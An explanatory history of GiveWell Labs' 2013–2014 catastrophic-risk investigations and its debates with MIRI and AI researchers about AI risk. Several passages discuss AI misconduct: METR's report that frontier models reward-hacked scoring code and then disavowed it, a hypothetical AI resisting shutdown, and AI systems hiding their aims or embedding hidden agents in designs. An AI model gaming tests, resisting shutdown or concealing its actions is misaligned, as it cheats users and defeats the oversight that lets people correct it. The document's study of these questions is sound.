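# GiveWell Labs' 2013–2014 investigations of catastrophic risks and AI

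## GiveWell Labs and its survey of global catastrophic risks

GiveWell is an American charity evaluator. It studies charities in depth and publishes a short list of those where it thinks a donation does the most good, such as the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets. GiveWell Labs was the part of the organisation that looked for giving opportunities beyond that list. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, later separated from GiveWell, and is now called Coefficient Giving. In 2013 and 2014 its staff surveyed threats to humanity as a whole, including asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI), to decide which a philanthropist should pay to reduce.

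### From proven charities to causes

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, launched GiveWell Labs in September 2011 to avoid two constraints on GiveWell's work. Karnofsky (2011) explained in *Announcing GiveWell Labs* that GiveWell had fixed its areas of focus in advance and turned away charities outside them. It also had to recommend organisations without knowing how much money they would receive as a result, so it could not recommend groups that needed a specific sum for a project. GiveWell Labs would consider any giving opportunity in any field. GiveWell assigned about a quarter of its research time to the new project, and donors committed at least $1 million before it had found anything to fund.

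GiveWell also had a somewhat commercial reason for starting GiveWell Labs, since its influence came mostly from its largest donors, and people who give more than $1 million a year generally want to fund whole projects. Karnofsky (2011), in *Why GiveWell Labs?*, conceded that a funder who works across many fields will struggle to judge unlike projects consistently and will miss what specialists learn from their own failures. He thought specializing was the worse mistake, because a newcomer cannot know which field holds the best opportunities, and the choice of field may matter more than any later decision. GiveWell Labs was still small in 2013, when GiveWell tracked $17.36 million in donations to its top charities and $0.90 million to recommendations from GiveWell Labs.

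Most of the money for the new work was to come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011. In June 2012 the two organisations announced that they would "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped. In *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, Karnofsky (2012) called this arrangement relatively unusual. The organisations shared a list of priorities and divided the research, but Good Ventures wrote in *Teaming Up With GiveWell* that each kept full authority over its own funds. GiveWell hoped that other philanthropists would join later.

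By May 2013, the staff had stopped looking for single projects and begun to compare causes. GiveWell (2013) defined a cause roughly as a set of problems or opportunities where the people working on them are likely to interact and evaluating them requires overlapping knowledge. The staff changed their approach because of experiences such as trying to assess the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence. Although they already knew the organization well, they found they first had to survey who else funded such work.

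A cause could then pass through several stages. A shallow investigation took about 20 hours, though some took much longer, and Karnofsky said it usually involved one to three conversations. The investigator asked what the problem was, what could be done about it and who was already working on it. A medium-depth investigation involved many conversations and aimed to include a representative range of people in the field. GiveWell first expected each to take about three months and hoped to hire outside contractors, but found no suitable ones. A deep investigation came next, probably with "learning grants", which were made partly to find out what a field was like from the inside.

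The last stage was to commit to a cause. Karnofsky's March plan, *GiveWell Labs* (2014), described this as having at least one employee spend a substantial part of their time on the cause for several years, with $5–30 million a year available. He wanted to commit to causes in two categories, US policy and global catastrophic risks, by the end of 2014, and expected no more than one to three in each. He called this a stretch goal with a substantial chance of failure. By March, the staff had completed 19 shallow and two medium-depth investigations. GiveWell's *Research Meeting* (2013) notes had mentioned a list of about 100 possible subjects.

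The order in which GiveWell Labs took up those subjects is a poor guide to what its staff thought important. *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)* (Karnofsky 2013) still described the aim as "learning how to learn", and the staff often chose a cause because they had a workable plan for investigating it. They looked at asteroids and volcanoes early partly because scientists could quantify the risks.

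### Three criteria, and a category that fails one of them

GiveWell compared causes by importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how far money can help) and crowdedness (how much others already do), preferring less crowded causes. It used "global catastrophic risk" (GCR) to mean a risk "bad enough to change the very long-term trajectory of humanity" for the worse. Such a change could range from a dramatic slowdown in the rise of living standards to the end of industrial civilisation or human extinction.

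In June 2014, Alexander Berger, the analyst who had led most of the investigations, applied the criteria to the whole category. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, he pointed out that most natural catastrophes are so improbable that their expected toll is perhaps hundreds or thousands of deaths a year. The category's importance therefore depended on new technologies, which could be much more dangerous, and on the future generations who would be lost if civilisation ended. GiveWell listed how much moral weight to give those generations among its unsettled questions.

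Global catastrophic risks looked favourable on crowdedness, because insurers and the governments of rich countries, which normally guard against disasters, appeared to pay them little attention. Much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people not yet born, who cannot hold anyone to account, and the rest is spread so widely among living people that no group has a strong reason to lobby for it. A foundation can wait decades for a result, so Berger thought a new funder might find easy gains that others had left.

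Tractability was the weakest of the three criteria. Humanity has little practice with such events and may have to get its response right the first time. A donor who pays to prevent something that was unlikely anyway will also struggle to learn whether the money made a difference. Berger tentatively concluded that strength on the first two criteria outweighed this weakness. This was a judgement, not a calculation of good done per dollar, in which the three factors would multiply and a tractability close to zero would cancel any amount of importance. Berger allowed for this by saying that deeper study of particular risks could change his conclusion.

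### The risks one by one

Karnofsky had published an overall list in May 2013. He had been arguing that economic and technical progress is good for humanity on the whole, and he regarded global catastrophe as the most worrying objection. Karnofsky (2013), in *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks*, named seven possibilities:

- more powerful technology, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI, making wars, terrorism and accidents more dangerous
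- a natural pandemic
- climate change
- a lasting slowdown in innovation
- scarcity of some key resource, such as oil or water
- an asteroid, supervolcano or solar flare
- an oppressive government with power over a large part of the world

The list had no separate entry for AI. Karnofsky thought everything on it was quite unlikely to cause complete extinction within the next hundred years or so. He reasoned that superpowers would hesitate to use a weapon that could destroy everyone, that rogue groups had a poor record of obtaining the most powerful weapons, and that people in remote places or government refuges would probably survive. This reasoning suits weapons and diseases, but it does not cover a threat that keeps growing after the first disaster, which is how Carl Shulman, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described AI to GiveWell four months later.

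Asteroids were the best-measured risk. Open Philanthropy's *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013), which like several of these write-ups now carries the organisation's later name, used NASA's count of objects more than a kilometre across. Astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981, or 93%, including all those of the size that probably killed the dinosaurs, and none of the 911 threatened the Earth in the next few centuries. The remaining risk was an average of 91 deaths a year, with the deaths from very rare impacts spread over all the years without one. About $20 million a year was spent on the search, compared with the $50 million that the US National Research Council thought necessary to find 90% of smaller objects above 140 metres by 2030. In 2022, a mission successfully changed an asteroid's orbit, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General.

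Volcanoes looked more dangerous and less manageable. Eruptions as large as Tambora's happen every few hundred years. Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815 and is believed to have caused crop failures as far away as New England the following summer. Open Philanthropy's *Large Volcanic Eruptions* (2013) gave estimates ranging from one every 10,000 years to one every 30,000 years for the next size up, which could bury millions of square kilometres in ash. Published frequencies for the size above that differed a thousandfold. Nobody can prevent such an eruption, but there was some reason to hope that better monitoring might give years of warning, enough time to store food.

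GiveWell's *Nuclear security* (2013) did not estimate the likelihood of nuclear war. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the staff that the greatest danger was between India and Pakistan, where a terrorist attack could set off a conventional war and then a nuclear one. Foundations were already spending about $31 million a year on nuclear security.

Biosecurity covered natural pandemics, biological weapons and "dual use" research, which can be used for harm as well as good. The staff guessed that natural pandemics were the largest current threat; the 1918 flu killed about 50 million people. They expected engineered threats to grow, and pointed to experiments that aimed to make H5N1 bird flu pass between ferrets, which stand in for humans in the laboratory. GiveWell's *Biosecurity* (2014) reported about $5.6 billion of US federal spending in 2012, less than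 a tenth of it for programmes concerned only with biosecurity. The only foundation known to have a dedicated programme, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, spent about $1.5 million on it in 2011.

GiveWell Labs gave geoengineering, large-scale intervention in the climate, one of its few medium-depth investigations. The staff concentrated on spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, as volcanoes do. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C the following year. The method might be cheap and fast in an emergency, but it would not reduce ocean acidity and might bring drought to some regions. If the spraying suddenly stopped, temperatures would rise faster than under ordinary climate change. Open Philanthropy's *Geoengineering Research* (2013) argued that research would be worthwhile even if it showed that the method fails, since a government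 in a crisis would need to know that too. The staff could identify only about $11 million a year of funding for work on reflecting sunlight.

GiveWell also looked for measures that would help against many risks at once. It paid Nick Beckstead, who later joined its staff, to study disaster shelters, and his findings were pessimistic. Government bunkers, submarine crews and isolated communities already gave some protection. A new shelter would prevent extinction only if a disaster killed everyone outside and spared those inside. The only plausible case Beckstead found was an engineered pandemic, and GiveWell accepted in *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (2014) that there were better ways to fight one.

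The general overview followed in February 2014. GiveWell called the inquiry behind it "rather cursory", and it consisted mainly of conversations with Shulman and with Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) reported no reliable estimate of the total danger. GiveWell guessed, "with very limited confidence", that risks from new technology were significantly higher than natural ones and would grow. The organisations working on catastrophic risks in general had a few million dollars a year between them. The two largest, the Future of Humanity Institute and the AI-focused Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had about $1.1 million each.

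In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), Shulman distinguished disasters from which humanity would recover from existential risks, which would end its history or permanently cripple its prospects. A donor can compare preventing the first kind with providing bednets, since both affect lives and wealth. The value of preventing the second kind depends on the worth of future generations and on how long the danger lasts. If humanity faced a constant 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction every year, civilisation would survive for 1,000 years on average, so saving it once would add only about that long. If the danger later fell, saving it once would protect a far longer future. Shulman thought AI was a larger existential risk than nuclear winter, because a nuclear winter would ease with time and let survivors rebuild, whereas a hostile AI system would become more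 capable.

Baum was more cautious about numerical estimates. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), he said that he and two colleagues had built a detailed model of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and that its estimates for a given year spanned several orders of magnitude. He believed, with low confidence, that catastrophic risk was rising on balance as technology developed.

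Two conversations are weak evidence for an overview of this size, and both men worked at institutes devoted to the subject. Shulman warned that people who think these risks are large are more likely to write about them, a concern that applies to GiveWell's advisers as well as to the literature. Berger later acknowledged that most people who compared catastrophic risks broadly had links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and that GiveWell also had strong ties to it.

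### Natural and human-made risks

In June 2014 Berger supported the guess about technology with a firmer argument. *Homo sapiens* has existed for several hundred thousand years. If natural hazards had given it a 10% chance of extinction in every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving 300,000 years would have been 0.9^30, or about 4%. Since it did survive, the true natural rate is probably lower. Even a 10% risk every 10,000 years is only about 0.1% per century.

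Berger noted that this argument is subject to anthropic bias. However dangerous the past was, anyone who looks back will find that their ancestors survived, so survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. The argument also concerns only extinction. Humanity could have lived through several catastrophes that would meet GiveWell's broader definition of a GCR.

Berger therefore checked the argument against particular hazards. The National Research Council put the chance of an asteroid impact that might cause a global catastrophe at 1 in 700,000 a year, or 1 in 7,000 over a century. NASA had tracked 93% of the objects large enough to cause one, and none of those was on course to hit the Earth. If the other 7% carry a proportional share of the original risk, the remaining risk is 7% of 1 in 7,000, or about 1 in 100,000 for the century. Comets might add about the same amount. The estimated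 chance of a volcanic eruption large enough to cause major crop failures was below 1% per century.

Human-made risks have no such record. Nuclear weapons and biotechnology are only decades old, and the most dangerous technologies may not exist yet. The lack of a record removes a reason for thinking the danger is low, though it does not prove that the danger is high. The staff had to rely on judgement instead.

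### The shortlist of June 2014

| Risk | Likelihood | Existing funding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Earth asteroids | About 1 in 100,000 per century | About $20 million a year for detection | Tractable, but small and relatively crowded |
| Large volcanic eruptions | Under 1% per century for major crop failures | Little, mostly for basic science | No means of prevention |
| Geomagnetic storms | Severe storm about once in 200 years; experts dispute the damage | No known philanthropy above single-digit millions a year | Needed further study |
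| Nuclear war | No estimate | About $31 million a year from foundations, plus governments | Grave, but crowded |
| Climate change | No figure for the extreme case | Hundreds of millions a year from US philanthropy | Crowded, apart from geoengineering |
| Biosecurity | Uncertain; perhaps 1% or more in 50–100 years | About $5.6 billion from the US government; very little from foundations | First choice |
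| Geoengineering | Uncertain; perhaps 1% or more in 50–100 years | About $10–11 million a year | Second choice |

The 1% in the table is Berger's rough guess at the chance of harm extreme enough to alter the course of civilisation, and he called such risks very difficult to quantify. Biosecurity ranked first because it combined a credible present threat, pandemic influenza, with a more speculative one, engineered pathogens, and a single programme could address both. Many of the people GiveWell consulted also thought that preparations were poor and that there was room for a new funder.

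Biosecurity's lead depended on how crowdedness is measured. Governments spent billions on it, yet Berger ranked it as uncrowded and nuclear security as crowded because he gave most weight to philanthropic money. He argued that foundations have different incentives from governments, and that a small grant might influence a much larger public budget. That is plausible, but foundations could try the same with nuclear policy, and Berger still wanted to know whether important gaps remained there.

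Berger had two reasons for interest in geoengineering. Climate change might turn out much worse than expected, which would make a fast response valuable. The technique might also be cheap enough for one small country to use alone, which could start a conflict unless governments had agreed on rules. Critics feared that research would weaken the will to cut emissions. Berger thought this relatively unlikely, and said GiveWell wanted to improve information and governance, not to promote the technique's use.

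He had little confidence that the list was correct and did not yet know in detail what GiveWell would fund in either field. Both causes still led in October, when Karnofsky (2014) warned in *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* that the commitments might slip a couple of months past the end of the year. AI was provisionally third on the June shortlist. GiveWell had not yet published a write-up on it, and its staff disagreed about whether it belonged there.

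## The argument with MIRI, 2011–2014

Karnofsky first heard the case for worrying about AI in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from people close to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in early 2013. The institute wanted the first machine smarter than humans to have goals that people would endorse. Its research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky called such a machine "Friendly AI". He had also written the Sequences, a large collection of online essays on rationality that drew many readers to the institute's cause. Some of GiveWell's followers asked whether they should give to the institute. Karnofsky said in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) he knew the subject only from two blogs and talking to the institute's president.

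### Tools and agents, 2011–2012

Early in 2011, Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's fellowship programme, and some of Murray's colleagues. The institute spent about $500,000 a year and had no immediate plans for more money, so the practical question was whether its existing donors should keep giving. In the interview notes, Karnofsky (2011) accepted that an AI with the wrong goals could destroy humanity and that building a Friendly one first would do enormous good. He doubted that this team could do it, because few impressive people endorsed it and it had no patents or commercial products to show that its staff had rare insight. He suggested that they try to make something harmless, such as translation software. They replied that publishing generally useful knowledge about AI might help someone else build a dangerous one.

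Both sides rejected a popular argument for the institute, that even a tiny chance of saving the whole future outweighs any ordinary good deed. Yudkowsky had named this kind of reasoning "Pascal's mugging" as a warning.

Karnofsky then spoke to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who donated to the institute. Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who now runs the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster this century at 10% or more, and thought even premature research was better than none. Karnofsky compared such research to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Amodei suspected ideas such as "friendly AI" might not apply at all to the systems people eventually built.

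In the emails that followed, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published with the notes of the call, Karnofsky worked out his main objection. He thought a very powerful AI could work like Google Maps, which displays a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it, reject it, or add a condition and ask again. The AI would report what would happen if someone took a given action. He later called such a system a "tool", as opposed to an "agent", which acts by itself towards a goal.

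Tallinn answered that this arrangement would be unstable. Anyone could write a short program that put questions to the tool and carried out its answers, and the combination would be an agent. Karnofsky agreed that the tool would be extremely dangerous, but he was more worried that its owner would use it to seize power. He thought research on Friendly goals would do little to prevent that. Tallinn agreed but said the research might still help someone build a Friendly AI first.

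Tallinn and Karnofsky also disagreed about which kind of system would be easier to build. Tallinn expected early versions of an AI to help write later ones. Karnofsky pointed out that people had written the best chess programs themselves. He argued that a program could learn chess by trial and error in a simulation of the whole game, but nobody could simulate the whole world. He concluded that people would need to understand general intelligence before they could build it, and could then build the tool directly. The tool argument depends heavily on this premise, which the later success of machine learning has weakened.

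In May 2012, Karnofsky published a long critique on the website Less Wrong, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. Besides the tool argument, it covered the institute's lack of endorsements and achievements, its weaknesses as an organisation and the fallacy of relying on tiny probabilities. In a 2016 retrospective for Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky explained that he had assumed computer scientists ignored the institute because they knew of a strong objection to its work, and had guessed that the tool argument was that objection. He had little evidence for what the profession as a whole believed. His friends in technical fields often found the argument intuitive, and none of the institute's supporters had given him a good reason to expect agents.

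Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, read a draft. He said some of the complaints were correct, especially those about past competence, and the rest were incorrect but had not yet been clearly answered in writing. He put the tool argument in the second group. Karnofsky counted this candour in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had both published full replies by September. Karnofsky later said that some technical claims in Yudkowsky's reply still seemed unsupported. But he said Yudkowsky at least understood the distinction, which some supporters had denied or confused with something else. He also said he had meant the tool argument as an example of how badly the institute had formulated its problem, never as a decisive objection.

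### The meeting of October 2013

On 27 October 2013, Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss MIRI's strategy. He brought Amodei, by then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science. Karnofsky wanted to know whether MIRI should plan to build a Friendly AI itself or produce research for others to use, whether the technical problems it had chosen were likely to be useful, and whether it was trying to attract the right people. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page transcript of the meeting.

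Yudkowsky answered the first by saying that safety had to be part of a system's design from the beginning. He doubted that handing a set of results to a careless project thirty years later would make its AI safe. Muehlhauser compared the task to writing autopilot software, where engineers choose a different architecture because they need guarantees about how the system will behave.

Much of the day's discussion was about what could count as a guarantee. Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical ones were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky trusted statistics only when new cases resembled the ones already tested. If someone draws 1,000 balls from a barrel without a failure, the next draw from the same barrel will probably be fine too. But if an AI behaves well in 10,000 simulations and then becomes far more intelligent, its situation no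 longer matches the tests, because it may have options that it never had during them.

Yudkowsky also worried that errors could accumulate in systems that rewrite themselves. If each change carries an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of corrupting the system's goals, the chance that the goals are still intact after 1,000 changes is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. He therefore wanted something close to a mathematical proof at the point where the system modifies itself. He did not expect anyone to prove theorems about the outside world, and he said that ordinary logic was a poor fit for it. Steinhardt replied that a system fragile enough to fail through accumulated errors would probably not work well enough to become dangerous.

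They tested this on an example. An AI learns to make people happy, but its actual goal is to make them smile, and at first the only way to do that is to please them. Once it is powerful enough, it covers everything in smiley faces. Steinhardt called this an "extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei said that a system able to make people smile would need a detailed understanding of them. Yudkowsky agreed that it would understand them perfectly well. The programmers would have made the mistake, because they had watched it behave well and never learned its goal. An AI can notice and correct a false belief when its predictions fail, but having the wrong goal doesn't make its predictions fail.

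Steinhardt agreed that facts about the world cannot by themselves determine what a system should value, and that specifying goals was a real problem. But he expected companies to work on it anyway, because they would want AI to do things that are hard to describe. Some researchers were already trying to infer drivers' preferences from how they drove. Yudkowsky thought this was too simple, because the programmers had already specified what a road was.

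After Karnofsky's tool, the argument turned to question-answering systems. Steinhardt described one that would turn a question into a formal query, consult a large database and return an answer. Amodei was surprised to learn that Yudkowsky did not think such a system impossible or necessarily unsafe. Yudkowsky thought it would take perhaps fifty years longer to build than a Friendly AI, because people would have to design it without help from an AI that had its own goals. Steinhardt pointed out that software without goals already helped programmers write programs.

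Yudkowsky was more worried about a system that made plans for people to carry out. Someone might ask it to design a protein factory to cure malaria, and the design might contain a small new AI under a label such as "malaria cure efficiency enhancer". Amodei thought a good readout of the system's internal state would reveal this, but Yudkowsky doubted the readout would be intelligible. He thought AI researchers had always found methods that worked and tried to understand them afterwards. Steinhardt thought researchers did both together, because people have to debug their programs. Yudkowsky conceded that if Friendly AI turned out to be easier than he expected, it would be because AI systems were easier to read.

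Evidence from 2025 favours Yudkowsky on the flawed goal and, less clearly, on the internal state. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that leading models had exploited bugs in its scoring code instead of doing the tasks it set. When asked, the models disavowed such cheating, so they seem to have known that the user did not want it. The systems were capable, but cheating on tests is far from the catastrophe in Yudkowsky's example. On internal states, Amodei himself wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers did not understand how their own AI systems worked. He also described real progress in tracing what happens inside them, and hoped for much better methods within a decade. This is close to Yudkowsky's 2013 prediction that systems would be opaque at first and that people would later learn to read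 them, but only partly.

Karnofsky wanted to leave many of the hardest problems until better tools existed. He said the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI", and he thought pure theory had almost no chance of solving the problems. He believed that he considered Friendly AI harder than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky feared that once the tools were good enough, there might be no time left to use them, and that an AI able to help with such problems might itself be unsafe.

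They also disagreed about who could do the work. Karnofsky thought academics lacked only "cause neutrality", the habit of choosing a problem for its importance, and that good researchers would make progress if something other than its importance drew them to the subject. Yudkowsky said that people who proposed ways to make AI friendly almost never tried to break their own ideas, as a computer security expert would. Amodei objected that all of Yudkowsky's examples came from a field that barely existed. He argued that if people proposed weak ideas because they did not take the subject seriously, this was not evidence that they lacked ability.

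The difference was smaller in practice, since Muehlhauser spent much of his time trying to interest academics. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to approach people in Steinhardt's field and rely less on mathematicians. Yudkowsky believed MIRI would have to solve at least half of a problem before outsiders could work on it, while Steinhardt and Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough.

They had little time left for MIRI's research agenda, but they discussed one problem from it. An AI that wants to build the tallest possible stack of blocks has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it would then build a shorter stack. Yudkowsky wanted a design for an agent that would not resist. Steinhardt agreed that the problem mattered, but thought its hard version depended on other problems that researchers should solve first.

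The published record has limits as evidence. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript for clarity, length and privacy. Steinhardt drafted a list of the disagreements, which MIRI also published. Yudkowsky thought the draft expressed several of his views poorly, so he wrote his own versions. The participants dropped a couple of points because they could not agree on the wording.

### Existential risk and ordinary good works

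Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky again on 16 January 2014, and much of the early discussion rested on a misunderstanding. Karnofsky took "existential risk" to mean an event that would kill everyone more or less at once. The other two meant anything that would leave humanity drastically short of its potential, including a future in which it survived but never settled other planets. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, which includes a summary by Karnofsky that the others edited, says this confusion took up most of the first nine pages.

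Karnofsky and Yudkowsky still disagreed after clearing that up. Karnofsky saw the growth in living standards since the Industrial Revolution as recent and poorly understood, so he thought any catastrophe of unprecedented size might end it permanently. He therefore saw little use in separating existential risks from other global catastrophes. Yudkowsky replied that a disaster with a 90% chance of ending humanity's prospects is ninety times as important as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but doubted that anyone could estimate the chances well enough to use it.

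Karnofsky's main complaint was about "Astronomical Waste", an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It argues that the future could contain so many lives that reducing existential risk should come before almost everything else. Karnofsky said people kept citing it as proof that donors should fund work on existential risk, although it doesn't address how crowded that field already is. Yudkowsky agreed that this question was crucial, since each further donation to a cause does less good than the one before. He reread the essay and found nothing wrong in it, but wished it had included a warning against citing it this way.

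Karnofsky thought that people had a poor record of predicting the distant future but a good record of improving it by solving immediate problems. In the transcript, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) agreed that a richer world can pay for more unusual projects, including MIRI. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky feared that growth would also bring dangerous AI sooner. They argued that many people can work on AI in parallel, while safety research has to proceed step by step, so extra money would speed up AI more than safety. They were much less sure of this than of their other claims. Karnofsky said that advanced AI, if it came, was "overwhelmingly likely" to be good for humanity, and he thought this difference might explain the whole dispute.

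Karnofsky also explained how he chose between conflicting views of the world. If acting on one view might save a few lives and acting on another might save trillions, he gave the two views closer to equal weight rather than simply favoring the one with the larger number. Yudkowsky offered the counterexample of a ticket that pays its buyer $1 and has a 1-in-100,000 chance of costing someone else $1 million. The expected harm is $10, yet altruists who consider the probability of a harm but neglect its size will keep buying. Karnofsky answered that he treated well-founded probabilities differently from guesses. That answer addresses the ticket, whose odds are known, but not how much weight a guess about AI should get.

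Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky how much money he would need before he tried to fund work on risks such as bioterrorism, nanotechnology and AI. Karnofsky said it was less than Good Ventures had, and added, "I think we're probably going to do something." Because the question covered several risks, his answer did not commit him to funding AI safety, but he later said that putting some resources into AI was an option.

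### The emails

Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser continued by email in the following months. In what they called a "heavily edited" version of the exchange, they separated two claims they had been confusing. Yudkowsky had thought Karnofsky was saying that bednets were the best way to secure the distant future, which seemed absurd to him. Karnofsky's claim was about donors who know little. A good dentist who knows nothing about Africa and wants to spend a week helping people there should probably spend it working as a dentist. In the same way, someone with two hours a year to choose a charity should pick one they can understand. Yudkowsky found this much more reasonable, though he still thought anyone concerned with the distant future should keep looking.

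Karnofsky compared the case for MIRI to a get-rich-quick scheme, which a sensible person can reject without finding the flaw in it. Muehlhauser conceded that MIRI did badly on the quick checks outsiders use, such as whether established academics agree and the researchers have normal credentials. Yudkowsky thought the opinions of experts who had never studied the question were worth little. An expert's snap judgement may be poor evidence but still the best an outsider has, so both views could be right.

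Karnofsky accepted that human-level AI might arrive within fifty years. He was less sure that it would transform the world, but saw a high probability that he would come to consider this worth acting on as a philanthropist. He was least confident in MIRI's detailed account of what would go wrong and which skills would prevent it. His opinion of MIRI had risen because it had more technical talent than he had thought and Muehlhauser was trying hard to consult experts. He now guessed that MIRI was "onto something important that calls for at least some sort of action".

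Nick Beckstead, who had studied disaster shelters for GiveWell, took up the subject with them later in 2014. He argued that the case for putting the distant future first does not require anyone to value creating a life as much as saving one. On many moral views, he said, a mistake that made a very long future 1% worse would matter enormously. Karnofsky replied that if 1% improvements matter that much, the argument may favour making people healthier and richer over preventing extinction. He also thought that valuing the prevention of extinction at only about five times the lives of everyone alive would lead to most of the same conclusions.

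Beckstead first said that this more modest value would make shelters an obviously bad investment, but he withdrew the claim after doing the calculation. With ten billion people alive, preventing extinction would count as saving 50 billion lives. If the chance of extinction was 1% and a $1 billion shelter removed a thousandth of that chance, the shelter would save the equivalent of 500,000 lives, at $2,000 each. Beckstead did not believe a shelter would work that well. But his calculation suggests that the choice depended less on the size of the future than both sides had assumed, and more on practical facts about each risk.

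Muehlhauser had predicted something similar in the emails. He expected that after a thousand hours of research GiveWell would agree with MIRI that biosecurity and AI mattered more than asteroids, climate change and nuclear security.

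## What AI researchers said, and how GiveWell read their silence

GiveWell Labs began its own investigation of AI in January 2014, the month of Karnofsky's second meeting with MIRI. The staff already knew the arguments for worrying and wanted to find out why so few computer scientists had answered them. Karnofsky saw two possible explanations. Researchers might have "justified confidence that action is not needed now", or they might be doing nothing even though acting had a reasonable chance of helping.

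GiveWell preferred causes that few others funded, but a cause can lack funders for good reasons, so it mattered whether computer scientists had examined the danger from AI. If they had, and had concluded that it was not real or was too distant to prepare for, a new funder would be paying for work that the best-qualified people had rightly declined to do. If they had never examined it, their inaction was not evidence either way, and a modest sum might pay for the first serious study.

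### Three conversations in early 2014

Berger interviewed several senior researchers. Steinhardt, who had argued with Yudkowsky the previous October, joined some of the calls. GiveWell published its notes from three conversations and kept others private.

Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was the least worried of the three. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he ranked advanced AI below computer viruses and society's difficult choices about privacy, and thought it was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. He argued that criminals have strong reasons to write better viruses, while researchers have little reason to build an AI that threatens society.

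That argument applies to deliberate harm, but MIRI was worried about accidents, which can happen without a motive. Mitchell could imagine such an accident in the very long run. He was building a program called the Never-Ending Language Learner, which learned language passively, and there was interest in letting such systems send emails or host web pages. People could still mostly understand why these systems made their decisions. If a system became too sophisticated for people to understand, and had some reason to hide what it was doing, it might cause unexpected harm. He thought researchers should give such questions at least a little thought.

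Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, was much more concerned. Russell had co-written the field's standard textbook and advised the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he expected the effects of powerful AI to be large and probably good on balance, but he saw a very wide range of possible outcomes. A small improvement in an algorithm could already be worth billions of dollars, so he expected a race to develop and deploy the technology and expected regulators to struggle to keep up.

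Russell also doubted that anyone knew how to specify a machine's goals, because nobody could write a function that ranked every outcome acceptably. Training the machine with rewards does not avoid the problem, since someone still has to define when to give them. He thought a "theorem-prover", which only determines whether propositions are true, would be safer than an agent, because most of the harm would come through people acting on its answers. The main question would then be who should have such a system. Karnofsky had worried about the same question in 2011, when he imagined an AI that worked as a tool.

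Russell gave four reasons why his colleagues neglected long-term risks. Many did not take the subject seriously because they associated it with science fiction and with a fringe that mostly lacked technical credentials. Some took warnings as an attack on their field by people who feared technology. Studying distant risks would take time from current projects. The field was also fragmented and had no international body to set standards.

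None of these is an argument that the danger is small. But Russell was explaining why other people disagreed with him, and he may have left out their better reasons. He did mention one, which was that such technology was too far off to worry about yet. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had concluded this a few years earlier.

He thought the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework for studying the problem rigorously. He suggested bringing about a dozen researchers together for a retreat of one or two weeks to create one. Publishing it and getting some useful results would take a few more years. He thought the National Science Foundation or DARPA, the US military's research agency, would be likely to pay for a full programme only after that. This left a fairly cheap early stage for a private foundation to fund.

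Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University came closest to offering a technical counterargument. Many people who worried about AI expected a chain reaction in which a system improves itself, then uses its greater ability to improve itself again. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he did not rule this out, but he saw no evidence that it was likely. He said that systems that learn from experience run out of memory, and that very few people were studying how to make them forget. CALO, a digital assistant he had worked on, filled its disks in about a week. But this was an engineering limit of the time, which better storage or better methods of forgetting might remove.

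Dietterich also doubted there was much money in building AI with general human abilities, because machines are most valuable for tasks that people do badly. In the short term he was more worried about crime, such as malware that imitates a bank's customers or bots that spread false rumours to move share prices. He still wanted more work on safety, and said funding agencies were less interested in it than in making AI more capable. He would have welcomed foundation funding for meetings between computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and economists, and he thought grants would attract academics to the subject.

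The interviews did not fit either of Karnofsky's explanations neatly. Mitchell and Dietterich had thought about the danger and judged it remote, but the notes record only brief reasons, and neither pointed to research that settled the matter. All three saw some use in further work. The interviews are fair evidence that AI researchers had no decisive refutation of MIRI's arguments, but much weaker evidence that those arguments were right.

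### Berger and Karnofsky disagree

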